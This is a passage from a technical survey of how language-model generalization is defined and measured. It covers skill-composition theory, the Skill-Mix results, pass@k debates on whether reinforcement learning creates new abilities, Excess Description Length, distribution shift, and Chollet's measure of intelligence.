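If the model makes mistakes on 10% of texts and each text requires 8 skills, the theorem implies that at least 80% of skills have an error rate below about 31%. With 16 skills per text, the limit falls to about 24%, so the guarantee is stronger when texts require more skills. Averaging alone shows that at most about a third of skills can have an error rate above 31%, because the average error rate over all skills is also 10%. The theorem lowers that maximum to a fifth.

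### From single skills to combinations of eight

Arora and Goyal extend the result to pairs of skills by joining the texts two at a time. A joined text requires 2k random skills, which we can treat as k random pairs, and is about twice as likely as a single text to contain a mistake. If the excess loss then halves, the error rate on joined texts falls to the original rate on single texts, and the same theorem applies with pairs in place of skills.

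Halving the excess loss therefore gives the same guarantee for pairs of skills that previously held for single skills. Halving it again extends the guarantee to combinations of four. In the version of the Chinchilla formula that Arora and Goyal use, halving the excess loss takes roughly ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text. Training computation is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so each doubling of the combination size requires about 100 times as much computation.

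Suppose there are 10,000 skills and a model becomes good at most of them after training on 10 billion tokens. After three tenfold increases, to 10 trillion tokens, the larger model should be good at most combinations of eight skills. There are about 10³² such combinations. Even if every training token came with a different combination, the text would contain only one in 10¹⁹ of them. So the model must have learned to handle combinations it has never seen.

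This is the best argument that a classical measure predicts something new. It seems to contradict the earlier arithmetic, in which a rare skill hardly affected the average loss, because each combination of eight skills is far rarer than that skill. But nearly every new text contains combinations that the training text lacks, so a model with low excess risk cannot fail on most of them, because its loss on new text would then be high.

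Arora and Goyal acknowledge that the guarantee covers only text from the training distribution. If real texts tend to use the same skills together, most random combinations of skills rarely occur, and a model can fail on them with almost no effect on its loss. For example, a scientific article may combine statistics with chemistry but rarely with nursery rhymes.

The second assumption is also hard to check. Arora and Goyal prove that suitable questions exist for single tokens, but these are artificial questions about which of two word lists contains the next word. Nobody has shown that a set of natural questions about meaning would track excess loss closely.

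Joining texts also weakens the conclusion because the two skills in a pair may come from different halves of a joined text. A model can then succeed by applying each skill to its own half, but many new tasks, such as multiplying Roman numerals, require applying one skill to the result of another.

### Skill-Mix

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models can combine skills in one short text. It uses 101 language skills that Wikipedia describes, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. The model receives a random topic and k random skills, with definitions and examples, and has to illustrate all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences on that topic. The researchers needed more than seven minutes per question on average when they took the test themselves with k = 4.

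GPT-4 graded the answers. The table gives the percentage of questions on which at least one of three attempts earned full marks. In the strict version, answers got no credit for a skill they named, and the researchers removed the 17 skills most common in the RedPajama text collection.

| Model | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |
| GPT-4, strict version | 95 | 66 | 48 | 12 | 8 |
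| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | – |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 28 | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 22 | 5 | 2 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

Yu and colleagues also estimated how many of GPT-4's successful combinations were new. In RedPajama, they put the average frequency of a skill at no more than 1.44% of sentences and that of a topic at 0.22%, with at most 50 billion sentences in total. If skills occur independently, the expected number of sentences with five given skills and a given topic is at most

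0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 5 × 10¹⁰ = 0.07.

The training text would then contain at most 7% of the combinations, while GPT-4 succeeded on 12%, so more than a third of its successes must have been on combinations that were not in the text. For k = 6, the text would contain at most 0.1% of the combinations, while GPT-4 succeeded on 8%.

If each skill were only 15% more common, the 7% estimate for k = 5 would become 14%, and the argument would fail. For k = 6, the argument would hold even if each skill were twice as common. But Yu and colleagues checked independence only for pairs of skills, and they used RedPajama because GPT-4's training data are secret. *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025), which adapted the test, notes that logical and rhetorical skills overlap heavily, so some combinations of five may involve fewer than five separate skills.

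Grading is another source of uncertainty. LLaMA-2-70B graded more generously than GPT-4 and favoured models from its own family. Human graders differed more from one another than their average grade differed from GPT-4's.

*Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) says that Skill-Mix validated the theory's prediction. The scores support the predicted direction, since larger LLaMA-2 models generally did better and GPT-4 could combine more skills than any other model. But Yu and colleagues did not measure loss, so the test can't show whether halving the excess loss doubles the number of skills a model can combine. The models also had to write text, whereas the theory is about answering questions.

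Results from Zhao, Kaur and colleagues suggest that loss is only part of the explanation. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B on about 14,000 GPT-4 texts that used up to three skills each. The texts that combined skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. They then tested the model on combinations of other kinds of skill, such as logic and common sense, which it had seen only one at a time. The rate of full marks rose from 4% to 37% for three skills and from 1% to 9% for four. When the training texts contained only single skills, the rate for three was 5%, so most of the improvement came from practice at combining skills. The researchers point out that these results go beyond the theory, which covers only combinations of skills from the training distribution.

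Later researchers have mostly adapted Skill-Mix instead of repeating it, partly because Yu and colleagues published only 10 of its skills so that models couldn't train on the test. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) taught a 3-billion-parameter model two kinds of logical argument separately, by adding new tokens to its vocabulary. The model could then use both in one text, although it had never trained on them together.

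Newer tests with a different design suggest that combining skills remains harder than using them separately. *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (2026) tested eight commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on questions asked either on their own or as part of a longer task requiring several skills. Every model's accuracy fell by 4% to 10% in the longer task, and the most capable models had the smallest drops. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) also found gaps between performance on separate and combined skills, and reported that skills can interfere with each other even when each is robust by itself.

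### The missing inputs

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether the next model will be able to combine organic chemistry with a particular programming language. Arora and Goyal's theorem covers most combinations, but the mistakes can fall anywhere, so this combination may be one of the exceptions. They also say their theory can't predict how fast loss will fall within one area, such as mathematics or coding. The overall loss could halve while the loss on chemistry barely changed. The forecaster would need to know how the remaining errors are spread over the skills, which can't be worked out from the overall loss.

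In principle, researchers could use the quantization model to answer the question for a single skill, but they would need a list of skills and the frequency of each. Yu and colleagues' estimates show that researchers can count skills they have already named, at least when the training text is public. The attempt to discover skills automatically used the smallest Pythia model and only tokens that model already predicted well, so it could not have found a skill the model lacked.

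Other theories have the same difficulty. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) uses a random graph in which a line between two skills means the model can combine them. When the average number of lines per skill passes 1, a large connected group suddenly forms, and the model can perform a task if all the skills it requires belong to that group. At an average of 0.9 lines, there is no such group. At 1.5, it contains 58% of the skills, and at 2, 80%. For a task that requires four random skills, the chance that all four are in the group rises from almost zero to 12% and then 40%.

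Here a gradual change produces a sudden gain. The theory also explains why tasks that mix skills of different difficulty improve more smoothly. *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (2024) uses a similar argument about skills that occur in the same text. But to predict when a real model will reach the threshold, researchers would have to measure how many pairs of skills it can combine. That again requires a list of skills, because they must think of a skill before they can count how often it occurs or test which others it combines with.

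## Does later training create capabilities or bring out existing ones?

These theories describe a language model's loss at the end of pretraining, but developers usually train the model further before people use it. They train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) or by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and receives a reward for right answers. If the model then succeeds at a task it failed before, the further training may have taught it a new capability or only brought out one it already had.

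Pretraining loss doesn't help determine whether later training creates capabilities or brings out existing ones, because a base model (the model at the end of pretraining) has the same pretraining loss whatever developers do with it later. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with about 7 billion parameters. On the MATH500 problem set, the model got 34.5% right in a single attempt before this training and 76.3% after it. Developers could measure the trained model's loss on web text again, but reinforcement learning doesn't aim to reduce that loss, so it might rise while the model gets better at mathematics.

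### Training on the model's own answers

Supervised fine-tuning uses a fixed set of examples, so the risk, the generalization gap and the excess risk are all well defined for the source of those examples. These quantities are harder to apply to reinforcement learning. In its usual form for mathematics and programming, a program checks each answer and returns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training tries to maximize the average reward for the model's own answers to problems from a fixed source.

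The failure rate on the problems is still a well-defined risk, because the problems have a fixed distribution. But the model learns from text it writes itself, and every update changes the distribution of that text. The classical bounds assume that the source of the examples does not depend on the model, which is false here.

In GRPO, a common algorithm, the model answers each problem several times. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. If one answer out of eight is right, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the right answer scores about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

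If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a group of eight attempts has about an 8% chance of including a right answer. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, the chance is 0.0008%. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce successes that the model already produces, which is the main theoretical reason to doubt that it can create abilities from nothing.

### Pass@k

To find out whether a base model already has an ability, researchers give it many attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

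pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The model in the earlier example, which succeeds in 1% of attempts, has a pass@128 of 72% and a pass@256 of 92%. If having the ability means succeeding at least 90% of the time, the model has it when allowed 256 attempts but not when allowed only one.

A single batch of k attempts would give a noisy estimate, so researchers generate more than k answers and calculate the chance that a random k of them would include a right one. With 2 right answers out of 256, for example, pass@128 is 1 − (128 × 127)/(256 × 255), or about 75%.

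A benchmark's pass@k is an average over its problems, so the ranking of two models can depend on k. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 10% of attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves six of them in 90% of attempts and never solves the other four. Its pass@1 rises from 10% to 54%, but its pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 60%.

A high pass@256 is useful only to someone who can recognize a right answer. A programmer with a good set of tests can run 256 candidate programs and keep one that passes. But someone who can't check the answers to a mathematics problem, and whose model is right 1% of the time, gets about two or three right answers out of 256 and can't tell which they are.

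### What the base model could already do

Yue and colleagues argue that current reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding answers it could already reach. They compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and visual problems, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the starting models generally overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters was ahead of its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

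The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models had not. On AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a range of programming problems, another trained model solved 20, 19 of which its starting model had also solved.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the base model's successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed 12 of the 30 problems as too easy to guess, and the pattern remained. They also read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest remaining problems. The base model gave at least one valid solution to five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model to four out of six. Luck is also an unlikely explanation for the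 programming results, because a program has to pass all its tests.

Their second argument is weaker. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers was as low as on the base model's own more typical answers, and they conclude that the trained model's lines of reasoning were already present in the base model. But this test used only two problems, and perplexity is an average over tokens. If the base model gives one crucial token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.1%, that token adds 6.9 nats to the total loss but only 0.007 nats to the average. The perplexity rises by less than 1%, although the base model would take the crucial step only once in a thousand attempts.

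Yue and colleagues also followed Qwen2.5-7B during reinforcement learning on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others from the same collection. The gap here is the accuracy on training problems minus the accuracy on new ones, with one attempt each:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 (%) | New problems, pass@1 (%) | Generalization gap (points) | New problems, pass@256 (%) |
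|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | −0.3 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 1.0 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 6.5 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 14.2 | 63.9 |

As the gap grew from about zero to 14 points, the model became better at solving new problems in one attempt and worse at solving them in 256 attempts. Someone who knew only the gap could not have predicted either change.

Pass@256 did not fall in every case. In a comparison of six reinforcement learning algorithms, three scored between 69.2% and 69.7% on the new problems, slightly above the base model's 69.1%. All six scored slightly above the base model on MATH500. These differences are too small to show that training added anything, but the results do show that training does not always reduce the range of problems a model can solve.

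One reason for the narrowing is that a trained model's answers are less varied, so extra attempts help it less. Sampling its answers more randomly, until they were about as varied as the base model's, improved its pass@k slightly. The base model still did better over many attempts, so the loss of variety explains only part of the narrowing.

By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger model, raised pass@k well above the base model's over the whole range of k. Further training can therefore add abilities when the data contain reasoning that the base model would hardly ever produce. Yue and colleagues suggest that better exploration methods and longer interaction with an environment might let reinforcement learning do the same, and they leave open whether much more training would eventually take a model beyond its base model's abilities.

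### From single steps to chains

Making a model more reliable at steps it can already perform can greatly raise its success rate on tasks that need many of them. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* uses this to argue that reinforcement learning does produce new capabilities. As with the ten-token answers, the success rates of the steps multiply. With five independent steps, raising the success rate of each step from 30% to 70% raises that of the whole chain from 0.24% to 17%.

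The paper tested this on four algebraic systems in unfamiliar notation. In one of them, the letters a to g stand for the digits 0 to 6 in base 7. Moving forward by "ad" (3) and then back by "ef" (33) is the same as moving back by "ec" (30). Qwen, Llama and Gemma models were trained on 12,800 single operations like this one, then tested on 800 problems that required two to five operations in a row.

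The untrained models had failed some of these problems in all 128 attempts. After training, the success rate was at least 12.5% on 22.6% of those problems, and it averaged about 60% across that 22.6%. Success on a whole problem also correlated well with the product of the success rates on its steps (0.69 to 0.96). However, training made Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations that they had previously done well.

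The paper counts these gains as new capabilities because it treats a problem as practically impossible for a model that fails all 128 attempts. But this result depends heavily on the number of attempts. In the paper's own example, a model with a success rate of 0.24% has a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts and a 91% chance in 1,000. With enough attempts, Yue and colleagues' test would classify such a problem as one the base model can already solve.

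Much of the dispute is therefore about what counts as "new". Both sides accept that reinforcement learning makes existing skills more reliable. For a user who needs the right answer at the first attempt, a rise in the success rate from 0.24% to 17% is a real gain, and a rise to 60% is a new capability for most practical purposes. But neither improvement requires the model to have learned a step it couldn't already perform.

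It is harder to show that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills often reached more than 69% accuracy on each, but in almost all cases they failed when a problem required combining two skills. On problems that called for a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. The algebra problems may have been easier to combine because every step in a chain followed the same rules.

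*Select and Improve* (2026) shows that the effect of reinforcement learning can depend heavily on a model's earlier training. Its problems chain several calculations in a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements), and the model has to carry results from one part to the next. Reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts greatly improved a model that had already trained on worked examples with two parts. Without those examples, the same reinforcement learning produced no improvement, even though the model could do the individual parts. The paper notes a tension with Yuan and colleagues (2025), who found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has, such as f(x) and g(x) into f(g(x)).

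A lack of rewards could explain the failure, because training has almost nothing to reinforce when the model almost never completes a chain. Training on easier problems first might help, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that such a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

Other results suggest that practice at combining skills carries over to larger combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which solving the second required the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters averaged 69.4% after training on the pairs, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on ordinary problems. A model with 30 billion parameters averaged 78.4%, compared with 58.5%. These are average success rates over eight attempts, so they measure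 reliability and don't show whether the models could occasionally solve such chains before this training. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but practicing the skills separately may not be enough for combined tasks.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, examined the structure of the solutions as well as the score. In their task, Countdown, a model combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers per problem than in training and produce expressions whose structure was absent from the training problems. They mastered balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones, and remained unreliable on expressions such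 as a − (b × (c + d)), where most of the operations are on the right. Two models with the same pass@k could differ in which of these structures they handle.

Together, these experiments give fairly good evidence that reinforcement learning can extend a way of combining skills that a model has already begun to use. The evidence that reinforcement learning can create a new way of combining skills from nothing is much weaker.

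Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the strong cybersecurity capabilities of its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview to general skill at coding and reasoning. A blogger's account, *claude mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), adds that, according to Anthropic's security team, these capabilities were a by-product that the company had not explicitly trained for. Outsiders cannot check this against the training data, which Anthropic describes only as a "proprietary mix" that includes private datasets.

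### Excess Description Length

Pass@k compares a model before and after training. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of what happens during fine-tuning. They hope it can distinguish bringing out an existing capability from teaching a new one. They consider this distinction important for safety because people with little data or computing power may be able to bring out a latent capability.

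Excess Description Length (EDL) applies to training on n questions with given answers. It uses losses in bits, so an answer to which the model gives probability q costs −log₂ q. The researcher goes through the examples in order, records the model's loss on each answer just before training on it, and adds up these losses. After training has finished, the researcher measures the average loss on new examples from the same source. Then

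EDL = (sum of the recorded losses) − n × (final average loss on new examples).

Suppose the recorded losses on five examples are 1, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 bits, which add up to 3 bits, and the final loss on new examples is 0.1 bits. The EDL is 3 − 5 × 0.1 = 2.5 bits.

These bits measure the length of a message between two people who start with identical copies of the untrained model and the same five questions. Only one of them has the answers. She sends them in compressed form, using short codes for answers the model considers likely, and both train their copies on each answer as it arrives. Over many messages, the average length is the sum of the losses, here 3 bits. Sending five new answers with the trained model would take only 0.5 bits. The difference of 2.5 bits is the information from the first five examples that now helps the model on new ones.

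Random labels contain no such information. Random yes-or-no answers take at least 1 bit each to encode on average, however long the model trains. Encoding a hundred of them takes about 100 bits during training, and encoding a hundred new ones afterwards still takes about 100 bits, so the EDL is close to zero. Zhang and colleagues found that a network can memorize random labels perfectly, but this doesn't help it on new examples. If memorization makes it confidently wrong on those, its final loss exceeds 1 bit and the EDL becomes negative. Donoway and colleagues' proof that EDL is never negative on average covers only training in which no update is expected to increase the loss on new data.

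EDL is related to the classical measures. Under certain conditions, as the number of examples grows, EDL per example approaches the training loss minus the loss on new data, which is the negative of the generalization gap. Like average loss, EDL gives little weight to rules that apply to few inputs.

Donoway and colleagues propose to distinguish elicitation from teaching by how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. They start from the fact that one example can resolve a lot of ambiguity about which response is wanted. The right response to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and a model that can already produce all three only needs to learn which one to give.

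Suppose a model has 32 equally likely ways of responding, each with a different answer, and the first example shows which is right. Encoding that example takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits, and encoding later examples takes none. EDL per example therefore falls from the start, from 5 bits after one example to 0.5 after ten and 0.05 after a hundred.

Teaching looks different if a capability has many parts. Suppose there are 100 parts, each example teaches one of them at random, and an answer costs 1 bit if its part is still unknown and nothing otherwise. After n examples, the expected fraction of unknown parts is 0.99ⁿ, so the expected EDL is

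100 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) − n × 0.99ⁿ.

EDL per example is only 0.05 bits after ten examples, because the model still hasn't learned most of the parts needed to answer new questions. It peaks at 0.30 bits at about 179 examples and falls to 0.10 by 1,000, when nearly every example repeats something the model has already learned. An initial rise in EDL per example is therefore the proposed sign of teaching.

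The direction in which EDL per example changes can be misleading. If a new capability has only one part, the model learns all of it from the first example, and EDL per example falls from the start, as in elicitation. EDL per example can also drop early while the model learns the answer format, then rise when it begins to learn the task itself. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer, not the words around it. EDL per example also depends on the training algorithm, so comparisons should keep settings such as the learning rate fixed.

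These examples are deliberately simple, and Donoway and colleagues rely on a companion paper for experimental evidence that the two patterns occur in practice. They define EDL for training on supplied answers, so it does not directly apply to reinforcement learning, where the model learns from solutions it writes itself. Researchers therefore cannot yet use EDL to settle the dispute about whether reinforcement learning creates new skills.

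## Which other definitions of generalization have been proposed?

Excess Description Length, like the generalization gap, scores a model on new examples from the same source as its training examples. Most of the alternatives begin by testing the model on examples from a different source. In *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) note that people use "generalization" for several processes: forming a rule from examples, applying the rule to new situations, and adapting it to a new context by analogy. The mathematical theories deal mainly with forming a rule, and they offer no general guarantee when test data differ from training data.

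### Risk under a changed distribution

The smallest change to the classical definition keeps the formula for risk but replaces the training distribution P with a distribution Q that describes the conditions in which people will use the model. The new risk, R_Q(h), is the expected loss of h on a pair drawn from Q. Training data provide information about R_Q(h) only if someone first specifies how Q differs from P.

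The spam filter in the first example misfiled 5% of all emails. Suppose 90% of April's mail is text and 10% is pictures of text, and the filter misfiles 2% of the text and 32% of the pictures. If half of May's mail is pictures and nothing else changes, the error rate in May will be 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 32 = 17%. An analyst who knows about the shift towards pictures can calculate this from April's mail alone. Wu and colleagues use the same kind of reweighting to apply one pool of questions to many environments.

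The calculation fails if the right answers change, for instance because spammers start copying a bank's notices word for word. The same email is then legitimate in April and spam in May, and April's mail contains no sign of this. It also fails if voice messages first appear in May, because they had probability zero in April and so have no error rate to reweight.

For any loss between 0 and 1, there is a general limit:

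R_Q(h) ≤ R(h) + TV(P, Q).

The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of examples under P and Q. In the first case, that set is the pictures, whose share rises by 40 percentage points, so the error rate in May can be at most 5 + 40 = 45%. This limit is much higher than 17% because it allows for a filter that gets every additional picture wrong. If the training and test inputs don't overlap, the distance is 1, and the limit is useless because it is at least 100%.

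Researchers seldom know either distribution, so they estimate the distance from samples. Ilievski and colleagues list several methods, such as the KL divergence between the features of training and test data. For language models, researchers often use perplexity instead, which is lower for more familiar text.

These methods measure how different the inputs look, which may have little to do with how hard they are for a particular model. A pair of equal numbers looks much like any other pair, but a model that has learned "greater than" instead of "at least" gets every such pair wrong. Ilievski and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that distinguishes oranges from avocados by color alone. It would misclassify a green, unripe orange, although the change is trivial to a person.

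Looking for a warning sign in the trained model doesn't solve the problem either, because none of the measures Nakai and colleagues tested was reliable in every setting.

This definition can't be applied until someone chooses Q, and people who ask about new capabilities often can't choose it. One alternative is to choose a family of distributions and use the worst result across them. For example, the filter's error rate in May can't exceed 32% on any mixture of text and pictures, as long as its error rate on each kind stays the same. Exact learning is the extreme case, in which the family includes every distribution of valid inputs. With a smaller family, the guarantee covers only the changes that someone thought to include, so a guarantee for text and pictures wouldn't cover voice messages.

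### New combinations of known parts

Compositional generalization is success on new combinations of familiar parts. For example, 20 verbs and 10 modifiers make 200 two-word commands, such as "walk slowly" and "turn twice". A researcher can train a model to carry out 150 of them and measure its success rate on the other 50.

If the researcher picks the 50 withheld commands at random, the training set will contain most verbs with seven or eight different modifiers, and the test is close to the classical kind. She could instead withhold every command that modifies one particular verb, so that the model sees "jump" only by itself in training and is then tested on "jump twice". Both tests use only familiar words, but success on the random test is weak evidence of success on the stricter one. A score for compositional generalization therefore means little unless the researcher reports which combinations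 she withheld.

Systematicity is a related property with a longer history. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that people who understand "John loves Mary" also understand "Mary loves John". People have both abilities because the sentences have the same parts and the same structure. If a model were fully systematic, a forecaster could treat its success on one combination as good evidence that it would succeed on untested combinations covered by the same rule.

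*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that current designs don't guarantee systematic behavior. Following the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, it accepts that neural networks can behave systematically, but says that this requires additional assumptions and doesn't necessarily follow from their architecture. The paper also cites the difficulty that large networks had with François Chollet's ARC puzzles. That evidence is now weaker, because by September 2026 a large model had almost completely mastered the newest ARC test. The argument about guarantees doesn't depend on test scores, though, and a model can be systematic in practice without any guarantee.

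Ilievski and colleagues report progress on systematic generalization in neural networks, often from adding components that mirror the structure of the problem or from training networks on many small tasks that require combination. They add that most of these results are empirical, which makes it hard to predict when a network will generalize systematically. In the experiments on further training, for example, models mostly failed to combine skills in *OMEGA* but did much better in *Composition-RL*, and researchers had to run the experiments to find out which would happen.

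The main objection is that someone has to know the parts and the rules first, and ordinary language often doesn't follow the rules. For example, a red herring is neither red nor a herring, so a model that always combined meanings by rule would misinterpret the phrase. Researchers can avoid this problem by using artificial languages, mathematics or computer programs, whose rules are explicit, but a model that succeeds on those may not succeed on ordinary text. Tests of rule extrapolation also need explicit rules.

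### Distance from a training example

A combination is either in the training data or not, but a task can be more or less similar to that data. In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, Shashwat Goel (writing as shash42) argues that people should stop treating "out of distribution" as a yes-or-no property. Language models can handle completely new phrasings and misspelled questions, so keeping the exact test questions out of the training data is no longer enough to make a test new. Developers who know only a description of the test can create similar training data and improve the score. Goel treats generalization as how far a system can correctly extrapolate from what it has seen.

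He concludes that a fixed benchmark soon loses its value, because developers can optimize for any distribution they can describe. But there are far too many such distributions to cover them all, and people keep wanting new things from the models. A reader replied that classical theory probably still holds for each next-token prediction, which is also where Finzi and colleagues' bound applies.

Goel's proposal requires a way to measure distance, and no single scale seems to fit. Adding longer numbers and multiplying Roman numerals both go beyond ordinary three-digit addition, but it isn't clear which is further from it. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) avoid this difficulty by building a scale for competitive programming alone. They start with a training problem and remove the features a test problem shares with it, one at a time.

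There are five levels, D0 to D4. D0 is the training problem itself, with a solution in Python. At D1, the model has to solve the same problem in C++. D2 also changes the story but keeps the required input, output and method. A problem about the fewest coins that make up a price could become one about the fewest crates that hold a number of bottles. D3 is a different problem from the same category of algorithm, and D4 is a recent problem chosen without regard to the training problem.

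Zhang, Cheng and colleagues used 64 training problems and 64 test problems at each level from D1 to D4. They taught a model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, in different ways: by supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions, by reinforcement learning, and by putting the solved training problem into the prompt without changing the weights. A method that memorizes more may also transfer more, so they compared the two trained versions at moments when both solved about 60% of the training problems. These are the success rates with one attempt:

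| Test problem | Before training (%) | Supervised fine-tuning (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) | Solved example in the prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D0: the training problem | 26 | 61 | 60 | 65 |
| D1: same problem in C++ | 24 | 41 | 54 | 57 |
| D2: same task, new story | 29 | 31 | 38 | 63 |
| D3: same category of algorithm | 24 | 19 | 33 | 17 |
| D4: unrelated problem | 22 | 22 | 35 | 10 |

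The two trained versions do equally well on the training problems but differ at every other level. Supervised fine-tuning helped with C++ but hardly at all when the story changed. This is partly because the model had learned to imitate the surface of Python programs. On average across the saved copies, 17.6% of its C++ attempts did not compile, compared with 5.5% after reinforcement learning. It had also learned which algorithm suited each training problem, but lost most of this improvement when the same task came with a new story.

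By contrast, a solved example in the prompt helps as much with a new story as with a new language, and it lowers the success rate when the example isn't a version of the test problem. (The paper reports 17% at D3 in one table and 10% in another, for what seems to be the same condition. Both are below the untrained model's score.) Adding pseudocode and a hint about how the two problems correspond raised the success rate at D2 from 64% to 80%, but made no real difference at D3 or D4.

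The more distant problems are also harder. Their average rating on the site's difficulty scale rises from 1,706 at D0 to 2,076 at D4. Scores therefore have to be compared with the untrained model's, so Zhang, Cheng and colleagues divide each gain by the largest possible gain. For reinforcement learning at D1, the result is (54 − 24)/(100 − 24), or 39%.

The results for nearby problems are fairly solid, because the advantage of reinforcement learning there also appeared with 256 training problems and with a second model of 8 billion parameters. Its advantage on distant problems disappeared in both checks, with all the methods scoring similarly at D3 and D4. Each level has only 64 problems, so the sampling error of one score can be as large as 6 points. The gain at D4 (13 points) is also larger than the gain at D3 (9 points), although D4 problems have no deliberate connection to the training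 problems. Reinforcement learning may have made the model somewhat better at programming in general, in which case the gain has little to do with distance from any particular example.

The method can also reveal a drawback that a single score would not show. With hints during reinforcement learning, the model reached 60% on the training problems after 60 or 70 steps instead of 170. At that point it did about as well as the version without hints at D1 and D2, but worse at D3 and D4. However, these results depend on one small field and on a scale that the researchers designed. They leave other fields to future work. As a check on the scale, they measured the similarity of the texts, which falls from level to level as intended. But it barely changes between D3 and D4 (0.37 and 0.35), so only the shared category of algorithm separates those two levels, and it made little difference to the results.

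### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Every definition so far measures what a system can do after training. Chollet (2019) objects in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill is a poor measure of generality, because developers can increase it as much as they like with enough training data or built-in knowledge. If a person plays chess well, we can infer that she is good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess. We can't infer this about a chess program, because its ability may come entirely from its programmers' intelligence.

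In the 1960s, a researcher named Evans wrote a program called ANALOGY that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Chollet argues that in such cases the developer has solved the problem in the abstract and written the solution into the program. The program may solve puzzles it has not seen before, but they are of a kind its developer already knew.

He therefore distinguishes system-centric generalization, which is success in situations new to the system, from developer-aware generalization, which is success in situations new to both the system and its developer. The error measured in statistical learning theory is system-centric and does not account for knowledge the developer has built in.

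Chollet also describes degrees of generalization:

- None. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by searching every possible game meets nothing uncertain, so it has nothing to generalize to.
- Local generalization, or robustness. The system handles new examples from a known distribution, such as new photographs of cats and dogs, after training on a dense sample.
- Broad generalization, or flexibility. The system handles a wide category of related tasks, including situations that its creators could not foresee. An example is a robot that can walk into any kitchen and make coffee.
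- Extreme generalization. The system handles entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with anything it has met. In 2019, Chollet's only examples were humans and possibly other intelligent animals.

The finite-class bound and its relatives are about local generalization. Most people who ask about new capabilities have broad or extreme generalization in mind.

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalizing. If two systems start with similar knowledge and practise an unfamiliar game for the same time, the one that plays better afterwards is the more intelligent, at least for games of that sort.

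The formal version attributes skill to a program and intelligence to the system that writes it. A task generates situations, such as positions on a chessboard, and scores the responses. The intelligent system produces a "skill program", which chooses the responses. During training, the system receives feedback and can write a new skill program after every response. During evaluation, the final skill program has to handle new situations without the system's help. A method for training neural networks would count as an intelligent system, and a trained network as a skill program.

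Chollet measures what went into the skill program in terms of information, using the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Prior knowledge is the share of this solution that the system already contained before training. Experience is the relevant new information that it received during training. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that one could not obtain from the simplest program that handles the training situations perfectly. In outline, a system scores

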